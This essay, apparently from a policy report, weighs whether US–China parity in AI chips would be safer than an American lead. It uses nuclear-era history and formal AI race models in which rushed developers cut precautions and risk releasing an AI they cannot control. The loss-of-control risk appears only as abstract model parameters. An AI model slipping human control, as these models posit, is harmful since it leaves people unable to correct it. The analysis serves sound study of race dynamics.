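During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had fewer bombs than most people knew. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 in 1945, 32 in 1947 and 235 in 1949. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

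The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and calls for preventive war grew louder. A year later the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned the speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

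President Truman's advisers rejected preventive war on moral grounds and also doubted it would work. In 1949 a military committee studied the existing plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent without forcing a surrender, and the Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe. In a 1953 memo, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally ruled out preventive war the next year.

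The US nuclear monopoly also gave Washington little control over Soviet behaviour. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when he had no atomic bombs and the United States had about a hundred. He lifted the blockade in May 1949 without achieving its aims, mainly because an airlift had kept the city supplied. Though far behind in the most important weapon of the time, he hurried to build his own bomb and relied on his army in the meantime, rather than attacking in desperation.

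Burdette and Demelash judged that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The United States had a similar motive in the 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. Its few hundred bombs could not have disarmed the Soviets, though, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do with a weapon that could disarm its rival.

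### Superiority and the missiles in Cuba

By 1962 the United States had about 20 strategic warheads for every Soviet one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had spent years boasting of missiles he did not have. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that the United States knew it was far ahead. Khrushchev had few missiles that could cross an ocean, but he had many medium-range ones that could reach American cities from Cuba.

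The Soviet Union sent 162 nuclear warheads to Cuba, about 90 of them for battlefield use. According to *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, the deployment doubled the Soviet missile force and in theory let it destroy 80 to 85 percent of American strategic weapons in a first strike. That would still have left the United States with at least 900 warheads, three times the entire Soviet strategic arsenal. Khrushchev was trying to narrow the American lead, but the deployment would not have brought the Soviet Union close to parity.

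Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. Historians disagree about which motive counted most. Even so, the Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence from the nuclear age for the second link in the parity argument, that a state far behind will take greater risks. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. Khrushchev removed the Soviet missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw the missiles from Turkey.

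The Cuban missile crisis also counts against the argument that parity is safer, because the immediate danger came from a Soviet attempt to catch up. Kennedy was willing to risk war over the deployment even though the United States would have remained far ahead. Supporters of chip sales can reply that Khrushchev acted in secret and against America's will, whereas a leading country that sells chips openly has chosen to let its rival gain.

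Khrushchev may not have needed nuclear parity. Many of his 44 intercontinental missiles stood on exposed launch pads and took hours to prepare, so he could not count on having much left after an American attack. A modest number of protected missiles would have solved that problem without matching the American force.

### What changed after 1970

The best evidence that parity made the Cold War safer is that the two sides began to limit their strategic weapons once they were roughly equal. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles and bombers. Moscow, which a freeze would have kept in second place, refused. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

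The freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 2,360 missiles and the United States about 1,710. The United States could accept the lower number because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, and the agreement restricted neither. Many senators still disliked it, and Congress asked that future treaties set equal limits. In 1974 the two governments agreed that each could have a combined total of 2,400 missiles and bombers. This sequence fits the suggestion that a country will not agree to give up its chance to catch up.

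But some agreements did not require parity. The two governments set up a direct communications link and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead. The 1972 limits also did not stop the arms race. Both sides put more warheads on each missile, and over the next 18 years they together added more than 13,000 strategic warheads.

The superpowers had about as many crises under parity as before it, though none of the later ones was as dangerous as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Political scientists have compiled a list of crises between nuclear-armed states, which includes seven between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1969 and seven from 1970 to 1989.

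The most serious confrontation under parity came during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt by itself if the United States would not join it in enforcing a ceasefire. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces. The confrontation ended within days, after Egypt dropped its request for superpower troops.

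In the autumn of 1983 the danger came from misunderstanding. Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and later that month a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile launch. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union readied some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Historians still argue about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack. The Soviet Union had far more warheads than the United States by then, so a shortage can't explain its leaders' fear. New American missiles due in West Germany would be able to hit Soviet command posts within minutes, before anyone could order retaliation.

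Americans had a similar fear, which they called the "window of vulnerability". From the late 1970s, critics of arms control warned that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based ones in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union did have enough warheads for this. By 1987 it had 6,388 on land-based missiles, so it could have aimed two at each of the 1,000 American missile silos and had more than 4,000 left. But American submarines carried 5,632 warheads. Even if half of those submarines had been in port and lost, the rest could have destroyed the Soviet Union as a functioning country.

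The improvement after the Cuban missile crisis also began too early for parity to explain all of it. By the end of 1963 both governments were behaving more cautiously, and the worst of the dispute over Berlin had passed. Yet in 1965 the United States still had five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Likely reasons for the change include fear of another such crisis and the Soviet Union's growing ability to retaliate.

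### Why equal numbers are not necessary

Most theorists of deterrence credit stability to second-strike capability. In the late 1950s the analyst Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that a large bomber force could fail to deter if an enemy could destroy it on the ground. What counts is how many weapons survive the first blow and get through:

retaliation = warheads × share that survives × share that reaches its target

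Suppose one country has 10,000 warheads at a few known bases, and only 0.1 percent would survive a surprise attack. If 80 percent of the surviving warheads get through, it can retaliate with eight. Another country has 250 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and 40 percent would survive. If 80 percent of those get through, it can retaliate with 80, although it started with one-fortieth as many warheads.

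Extra warheads also add less and less damage. Analysts working for Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, estimated the effect of one-megaton warheads exploding over Soviet cities. A hundred would kill about 37 million people and destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry. It is hard to imagine a government that losses on this scale would not deter. Four hundred would kill about 74 million and destroy 76 percent of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the share of industry destroyed by only one percentage point.

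Equal numbers of missiles can even be dangerous. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none left, so it gains nothing by going first. If each missile carries ten warheads, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. The two forces are equal in both cases, but in the second each country would have a strong reason to shoot first in a crisis.

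The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted a weapon that sounds purely defensive because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. By giving up most of their defences, the two superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other.

### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that mutual vulnerability could make smaller wars more likely, because both sides may feel freer to fight them if they are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war. Writers now call this the stability-instability paradox. Taiwan is an obvious case. If Chinese leaders were sure that Washington would not risk nuclear war over the island, they would have one less reason not to use force against it.

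The superpowers' record gives only modest support to the idea that parity encouraged wars on the edges of the Cold War. Soviet-backed forces won in Angola in 1975 and the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in 1979, both after the Soviet Union had reached parity in missiles. But such wars also happened when the United States had far more warheads. It had about 60 times as many as the Soviet Union when the Korean War began, and still had five times as many when it escalated in Vietnam.

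India and Pakistan are a clearer case. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and within a year Pakistani soldiers had crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir, apparently expecting a limited response. India fought to expel them but kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control. Nuclear weapons may have both made the war possible and kept it small.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that countries should rarely be able to use conventional force successfully under these conditions. A threatened country can adopt a nuclear posture that makes even a limited attack likely to escalate, so the attacker must limit the fighting further to avoid nuclear war. The risk of starting a smaller war therefore depends on the two countries' plans as well as the size of their arsenals.

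### China before and after the bomb

Second-strike capability and parity arrived at nearly the same time in the American–Soviet rivalry. China's case separates the two, because China never approached parity. The United States considered attacking the country before China had any nuclear weapons.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how the Kennedy administration considered stopping China's nuclear program. Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. In April 1963 the military chiefs listed measures ranging from propaganda and blockade to air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But they called an open attack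 unrealistic, and thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in or the conflict escalated.

Washington tried three times to involve Moscow. In May 1963 the Soviet ambassador refused to discuss it. In July Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because people without such weapons shouted the loudest. His reasoning resembled the modern argument that weakness makes a country reckless, though he also had political reasons not to plot against a fellow communist state. The third attempt, in September 1964, also failed.

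American officials looked for other ways to stop China's nuclear program. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed that Taiwanese commandos raid China's nuclear sites with American transport. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. In December, after Kennedy's death, the military chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It required so many flights that they suggested considering a nuclear attack on the same targets.

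Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to weaken the case for an attack. His October 1963 study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. He thought China wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack on itself, and the National Security Archive notes that his study credited them with "direct military value" for that purpose. A classified critique objected that Johnson had neglected how even a few Chinese weapons might restrain the United States, which would care a great deal about losing its two or three largest cities.

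Johnson's second study, in April 1964, examined an attack on China's nuclear facilities. He wrote that American intelligence might not have found all the targets. Destroying them would gain perhaps four or five years before China rebuilt underground, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in the meantime. Rostow sent the paper to the White House and described it as the broad consensus of the departments involved (Rostow, 1964, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*).

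On 15 September 1964 Johnson's superiors advised the president to let the test go ahead rather than attack without provocation, and he agreed. In the CIA director's record of the discussion, McCone (1964), *Memorandum for the Record*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk says he did not need to know the exact date of the test, because it was inevitable and he knew of no political action he would take.

China tested its first bomb a month later. In August, American analysts had predicted that China would not do so before the end of the year. They expected it to use plutonium and thought its uranium plant was behind schedule, but the plant had been producing weapons material since January. An attack based on their assumptions might have treated the uranium plant, the most important site, as a secondary target.

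These deliberations are hard to reconcile with the parity argument. The country that considered attacking was far ahead and wanted to stop a weaker country from catching up. It held back because the attack looked risky and unlikely to work, and because its officials had come to believe that a small Chinese arsenal would leave them secure. China could have retaliated only with conventional forces. A country's confidence in its lead can therefore prevent war, at least when the rival's gain looks small.

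China then kept a small arsenal for half a century.

| Year | Chinese warheads | American warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 | 31,149 |
| 1975 | 180 | 27,519 |
| 1985 | 243 | 21,392 |
| 2005 | 235 | 7,700 |

No country has invaded China or bombed its nuclear sites since 1964. The Soviet Union came closest. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island, and Soviet officials began hinting that they might strike China's nuclear facilities. One of them asked an American diplomat how Washington would react, much as Kennedy had earlier approached Moscow. That autumn China agreed to negotiate.

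In 1969 China had only a few dozen warheads and could not be sure they would survive an attack. They did not prevent Soviet threats to destroy its nuclear programme, and fear of those threats probably helped persuade China to negotiate. But the Soviet Union, with roughly 200 times as many warheads, did not attack. Over the following decades China built missiles that could reach the United States and put more of its force on mobile launchers. After that, the United States never made a comparable threat, despite having tens of times as many warheads as China.

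China's long reliance on a small nuclear force is good evidence, though not proof, that deterrence does not need equality. The United States and China were partners against the Soviet Union for much of the 1970s and 1980s, so they had little reason to fight. China has since stopped relying on a small force. It now has an estimated 620 warheads, and projections for 2035 reach 1,500. Better American missile defences and more accurate American weapons could explain that growth, since both reduce the number of Chinese warheads that would get through. But if Beijing wants the influence that comes with a larger arsenal, it does not share the theorists' view that numbers matter little.

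### Does superiority win crises?

Political scientists have tried to settle whether a larger arsenal brings influence by using quantitative evidence. Kroenig argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that it does. He started from the idea that a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks. Neither side wants nuclear war, but each can let the danger rise until the other gives way. A state that expects to suffer less in a war can tolerate more danger.

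In a simple model of a nuclear crisis, a state gains 1 if its opponent backs down, gets 0 if it backs down itself, and loses C if there is a nuclear war. It should stand firm as long as the chance of war is below 1 ÷ (1 + C). If C is 9 for one side and 19 for the other, the first will tolerate a 10 percent risk of war and the second only 5 percent, which gives the first a real advantage. If C is 99 for one and 109 for the other, the limits are 1 percent and 0.91 percent, and the advantage nearly disappears. Superiority therefore helps only if it greatly reduces the damage a state would suffer, which is difficult when its opponent has a secure second strike.

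Kroenig tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which he divided into 52 observations of one state facing another. Using regression to allow for other differences, he found that states with larger arsenals than their opponents were much more likely to achieve their basic aims. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later version of the analysis, found them over ten times more likely to do so than states with smaller arsenals.

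*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same journal issue, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It studied compellent threats, which demand that another country change what it is doing or give something up. Nuclear-armed states got their way in about 20 percent of cases, and states without nuclear weapons in more than 30 percent. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, counts only 10 successes by nuclear states among 210 threats. With a 20 percent success rate, that implies nuclear states made about 50 of the threats.

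Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to taking things. Bombing a disputed territory ruins it, and bombing someone else to get it would turn much of the world against the attacker. A state that demands something has also been living without it, so few opponents will believe that the state would use nuclear weapons to get it.

In an online exchange, Sechser and Fuhrmann re-examined Kroenig's 20 crises. The project that compiled the crises coded the side with nuclear superiority as winning only 10, which Sechser and Fuhrmann compared to a coin flip. They added that some of those victories were successes for deterrence. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, for example, the United States sent ships and China did not attack, but the United States had not forced China to give anything up.

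The coin-flip comparison is misleading because a crisis can end without a winner, as eight of the 20 in their own table did. The side with nuclear superiority won 10 of the other 12, losing only over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and Angola in 1975. If superiority made no difference, that side would win at least 10 of 12 about 2 percent of the time. But the United States was on the winning side in seven of the 10, and it also had the stronger navy and richer allies. In a crisis over Cuba, those advantages could matter more than the number of warheads.

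Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 events, so they provide less evidence than 52 independent cases would. Wallace's count of arms races had the same problem.

Kroenig (2013) in turn criticized the other study's data. In some of that study's results, threats succeeded more often when the state making them had weaker conventional forces. Kroenig found this so implausible that he thought the cases must be biased.

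Selection is another possible explanation. A weak state makes a demand only when it has an unusually good reason to expect success, while a strong one may make demands more often and of more stubborn opponents. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps neglect this problem. States can usually see a crisis coming, and those that expect to lose stay out of it. Those that remain are well matched, so the size of their arsenals no longer predicts the winner. Nuclear strength should influence the result only when a threat takes the target by surprise. If they are right, much of the effect of superiority may be to keep weaker states out of crises, and neither dataset includes crises that never happened.

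*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examines part of that missing evidence by asking who starts crises, and its results cast doubt on the view that the balance matters. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-examined Kroenig's finding and, as their title indicates, emphasized whether an arsenal can survive an attack. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that there is no single answer, because crises differ in whether either side has reason to strike first and in how well leaders can control escalation. A numerical advantage should matter most where it might allow a disarming strike.

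Neither result fully supports the parity argument. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a country that falls behind has less to fear than the argument assumes, because its rival can't easily use a lead to extract concessions. If Kroenig is right, the country behind has good reason to worry, but the country ahead also has good reason to keep its lead.

### Vulnerability without equality

The Cold War offers more evidence that mutual vulnerability made the world safer than that equal arsenals did. The superpowers were most afraid of each other's weapons when they thought a first strike might succeed. Soviet leaders felt that fear strongly in 1983, even though they had the larger stockpile. China deterred attack with a small fraction of the warheads its rivals had, and it became harder to threaten as its weapons became harder to destroy.

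Equality still had political value. The Soviet Union refused a freeze while it was behind, and American senators objected to a treaty that gave their side fewer missiles. Leaders care about status, and equal limits are easier to defend at home. But leaders could also accept unequal terms that made both sides more secure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

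The important question in applying this history to AI chips is therefore how an American lead in AI would affect China's ability to retaliate. China already has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities, and those weapons do not depend on China matching American compute. A large American lead would bring back the conditions of 1962 only if it threatened to make those weapons useless, or if Beijing believed it did. Chip sales might then reduce the danger, but so might more submarines, better-protected command posts or limits on missile defence.

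## Do models of technology races find close races safer or more dangerous?

In the best-known formal model of a race to build AI, close races are the most dangerous, and two exactly equal rivals are certain to cause a disaster. Later models show exceptions, mainly when luck strongly affects who wins or when the country behind is desperate enough to gamble. These models concern the danger that a developer in a hurry will release an AI it cannot control, which the nuclear comparison mostly leaves out.

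### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

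A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − g. Its AI would then work safely with a probability of about s − g, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team is therefore content to lose if:

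s − g ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ g/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the trailing team a reason to overtake. It chooses a safety level of s = g/e, where g is the gap between the teams and e is their enmity, or complete safety if g is at least as large as e. This matches the paper's result. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 80 percent at a gap of 0.1, 20 percent at a gap of 0.4, and zero at a gap of 0.5 or more.

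At exact parity, either team can win by being slightly less careful than the other. Each keeps cutting precautions to get ahead until neither takes any, which makes disaster certain.

The model measures the gap in the same units as precautions. If full precautions would delay a developer by a year, a gap of 0.5 is a six-month lead. A leader three months ahead would then run a 50 percent risk with an enmity of 0.5, and 75 percent with an enmity of 1. Estimates of the American lead in AI models range from zero to nine months, which covers almost every outcome in the model. Nobody has measured enmity or the delay from full precautions either, so the model is more useful for showing the direction of an effect than its size.

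The trailing team also benefits from being further behind. With an enmity of 0.5, its expected payoff is 0 at parity, 0.1 with a gap of 0.1 and 0.5 once the gap reaches 0.5, because it would rather lose safely than share in a disaster. A country that reasoned this way would welcome a large lead for its rival, but the Soviet Union refused a freeze on nuclear missiles while it was behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined what happens when teams know less about each other. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 1.

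| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from a second-place team close behind the leader. Either of the last two cases can be worse, depending on the model's parameters. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2, the risk is 33 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know everyone's.

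Adding teams usually increases the danger, but a leader that knows every team's capabilities bases its choice on its lead over the second-place team. If another American company is second, selling chips to a Chinese company in third place would not change the leader's choice unless that company moved up. This weakens the case for applying the model to chip sales. But the model assumes that all teams dislike each other equally. If Chinese companies would mind losing to an American company much more than American companies would mind losing to each other, a Chinese company in third place could still be the one that forces the leader to hurry.

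### How luck changes the result

In that model the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth a large risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption. They let the weaker performer win sometimes and describe the role of luck with a number m, which they call decisiveness. If d is a state's lead in performance after subtracting its precautions, then:

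chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 60 percent chance of winning when m is 4 and a 69 percent chance when m is 8. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the earlier model.

At parity each state has an even chance of winning, so a small increase in safety directly raises its expected payoff by half that amount. The same increase lowers its chance of winning by m/4 times the amount, and each unit of lost chance reduces its expected payoff by e × s, the difference between winning and losing safely. The two effects balance when s = 2 ÷ (e × m). With an enmity (e) of 0.5, equal rivals therefore choose complete safety when m is 4 and half safety when m is 8.

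Solving the equations for unequal rivals gives the following disaster risks, again with an enmity of 0.5 and both sides knowing the gap.

| Capability gap | Best performer always wins | Some luck (m = 8) | More luck (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 48% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 23% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 11% | 4% |

If luck plays some part in who wins, parity is still the most dangerous of the four positions, but only slightly more dangerous than a small gap. If luck plays a larger part, parity becomes the safest. Two equal states then have too little to gain from cutting corners on safety, while a state that is behind cuts them slightly to improve its odds. The certain disaster at parity in the earlier model therefore depends on the assumption that the slightest advantage decides the race.

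It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when researchers don't know which approach will work and high when they can predict what more effort will achieve. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American scientists could forecast when they would have a bomb, and the government spent heavily on the work. If larger data centres reliably produce better AI, the current race may resemble that later stage. If progress depends instead on unexpected discoveries about algorithms, the race would be less decisive.

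Whether rivals are safer knowing each other's strength also depends on how decisive the race is. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, full knowledge is safer than knowing only one's own capability when m is below 6, but more dangerous above that. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners on safety. Inspections that proved China and America were equal could therefore make a decisive race more dangerous.

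The paper's historical examples fit this idea only loosely. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it was close behind and sped up its space programme. In the missile race, the American air force wrongly believed the United States was far behind and pressed for more missiles, although by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Both episodes show how beliefs about who is ahead, and by how much, affect effort, but building many missiles is different from neglecting precautions.

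Parity might also leave two countries deploying powerful AI instead of one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's system can cause a disaster too, since each controls only part of the risk.

### A laggard with a reason to gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race between two states as a series of decisions about whether to use a technology now or learn more first. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state has some chance of moving up in every period. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a high risk of disaster, 11 percent in one example, compared with 1 percent for a less powerful version that it understands better. At the highest level, the technology is perfectly safe and guarantees victory.

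A simplified calculation shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose it expects to lose if it does. Deploying now would win with probability p and cause a disaster with probability d, and otherwise the laggard would still lose. If a disaster costs 1 and losing costs e, waiting costs e and deploying costs d + (1 − p − d)e. Deploying is better when:

e × (p + d) > d

With a disaster risk of 0.1 and a 0.3 chance of winning, the laggard gambles if enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 0.05, enmity must be above about 0.67. A laggard therefore gambles if it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of success.

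The full model has a similar rule, under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of progress. If enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the laggard's technology is high, a gap is more dangerous than a tie, because a laggard that catches up understands the technology better and can deploy equally powerful technology more safely. If the product of the two is lower, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and then both states deploy, so a tie is more dangerous. If the product is very low, neither state deploys until the technology is safe.

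This is the best support for parity in the literature on technology races, but it applies to chip sales only with a further assumption. The laggard in the model catches up by learning, and what it learns makes its technology safer. Chips would help China run more experiments, including safety experiments, but they would also let it train a more powerful system before understanding it. A modest shipment might even give a laggard that had no hope of winning enough hope to gamble. Rhodium Group's looser policy, for example, might narrow the gap without producing the caution that comes with a tie.

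Stafford and colleagues note that when a laggard is ready to gamble, the world might be safer if other countries helped it catch up, or if they helped the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gave up. They warn against treating this as a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk, whatever the gap between leader and laggard.

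They also find that safer technology can lead to more accidents. In one outcome of an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back as long as the most powerful version of its technology has at least a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers the chance to just below that, the laggard deploys too. So sending China safety research along with chips might not cancel out the danger from the chips.

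### The stag hunt and the value of trust

Parity might also help two countries agree to slow down, as Goldstein and Salib argue using their footrace example. Whether an agreement could last depends on what each country would do if it expected the other to hold back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this result by assuming that a country's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so no disaster, however large, could change the result.

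The main alternative is the stag hunt, named after a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Hunters prefer to wait for the stag if they expect the others to stay, and to chase a hare if they don't. The table gives one country's payoffs in an AI version.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
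| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above two-thirds. If the payoff for racing while the rival holds back were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however likely the rival was to hold back.

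Katzke and Futerman consider the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma of this kind, because racing increases the risks of both war and losing control. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, use the stag hunt to defend selling chips to China. In the Fortune China (2026) version, they base the comparison on AI being a resource that one user can share without using it up. But that doesn't show that both countries would rather hold back than race alone.

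In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain when one game turns into the other. In their model, two identical countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived added danger, both accelerate. If the danger outweighs the advantage, cooperation becomes stable, although both might still race. Because the countries are identical, the model cannot show whether a gap between them would make the race safer.

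Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the idea that a large enough danger leads to restraint. Tan argues that once a race is under way, a state expects its rival to deploy if it waits, so it faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or deploys, and only the prize for being first affects its choice. This holds only if waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. Waiting could reduce it by giving both states more time for safety work or by persuading the rival to wait too. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize with the loser, which is closer to Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory than to equal stocks of chips.

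*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of parity with a large gap. In its model, two states each choose to race or to "pause". If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of disaster. Pausing means putting safety first while continuing to work, so a pausing state can still win. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case where the loser gets nothing and the more capable state usually wins. It measures the harm from a disaster in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

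| Harm from disaster | Equal states | One state far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 4.2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 4.2 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Parity makes it easier to bring the weaker state into an agreement, since it will join when the harm reaches 1.6 instead of 4.2. This supports the suggestion that China is more likely to accept limits as an equal. But parity also gives the stronger state a reason to race. A state far ahead can be careful on its own, and the laggard's recklessness does little harm because the laggard will almost never win. When the harm is between 4.2 and 8.9, equal states need trust to reach the outcome that a large gap would produce without it.

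Making defeat less damaging has a clearer benefit. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, equal states can sustain a joint pause once the harm from a disaster reaches about 0.8, half the previous level. A credible promise about how the winner would treat the loser could therefore encourage restraint as much as a change in the balance between them.

### Waiting for the other side to catch up

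Most of these models treat a policy as a single choice, but countries can respond to each other as a race goes on. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or stop at any time, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and whenever the best AI is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

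At intermediate levels of danger, either permanent restraint or permanent racing can last. Restraint cannot last if the danger is too low, nor can racing if it is too high. In one example from the middle range, a leader's payoff falls from 0.3448 to 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would do better if they held back together.

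When restraint works, the lagging firm races until it catches up, while the leader waits at the limit of what safety research can handle. The two then advance together at the speed of safety research. In this model, parity results from the leader's restraint and is also a condition for later cooperation. If safety research is too far behind, the leader won't wait, because it would lose too much growth and face too much danger in the meantime.

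Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its best AI model for a time, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Openness helps in this model of the race because firms can respond to each other's moves, but in a single decisive contest it can show two close rivals that they have a reason to hurry.

### What the models leave out

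A defender of parity can accept all this mathematics because almost none of it concerns war. Emery-Xu and colleagues focus on accidents, though they mention that a state might attack a rival to stop its technology. That danger is behind Thompson's argument about Taiwan. The models also generally leave out the possibility that a laggard sabotages the leader's data centres or that the leader threatens retaliation.

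The defender can then argue that a higher risk of accidents is worth accepting for a lower risk of war. In the example with some luck, narrowing the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the risk of an accident from 23 to 48 percent. If a war would be as bad as an accident, narrowing the gap would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of war by more than 25 percentage points. A reduction that large is hard to believe, because Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. But in the example with more luck, the same change lowers the risk of an accident from 4 to 2 percent, so it would be worthwhile even if it didn't make war less likely.

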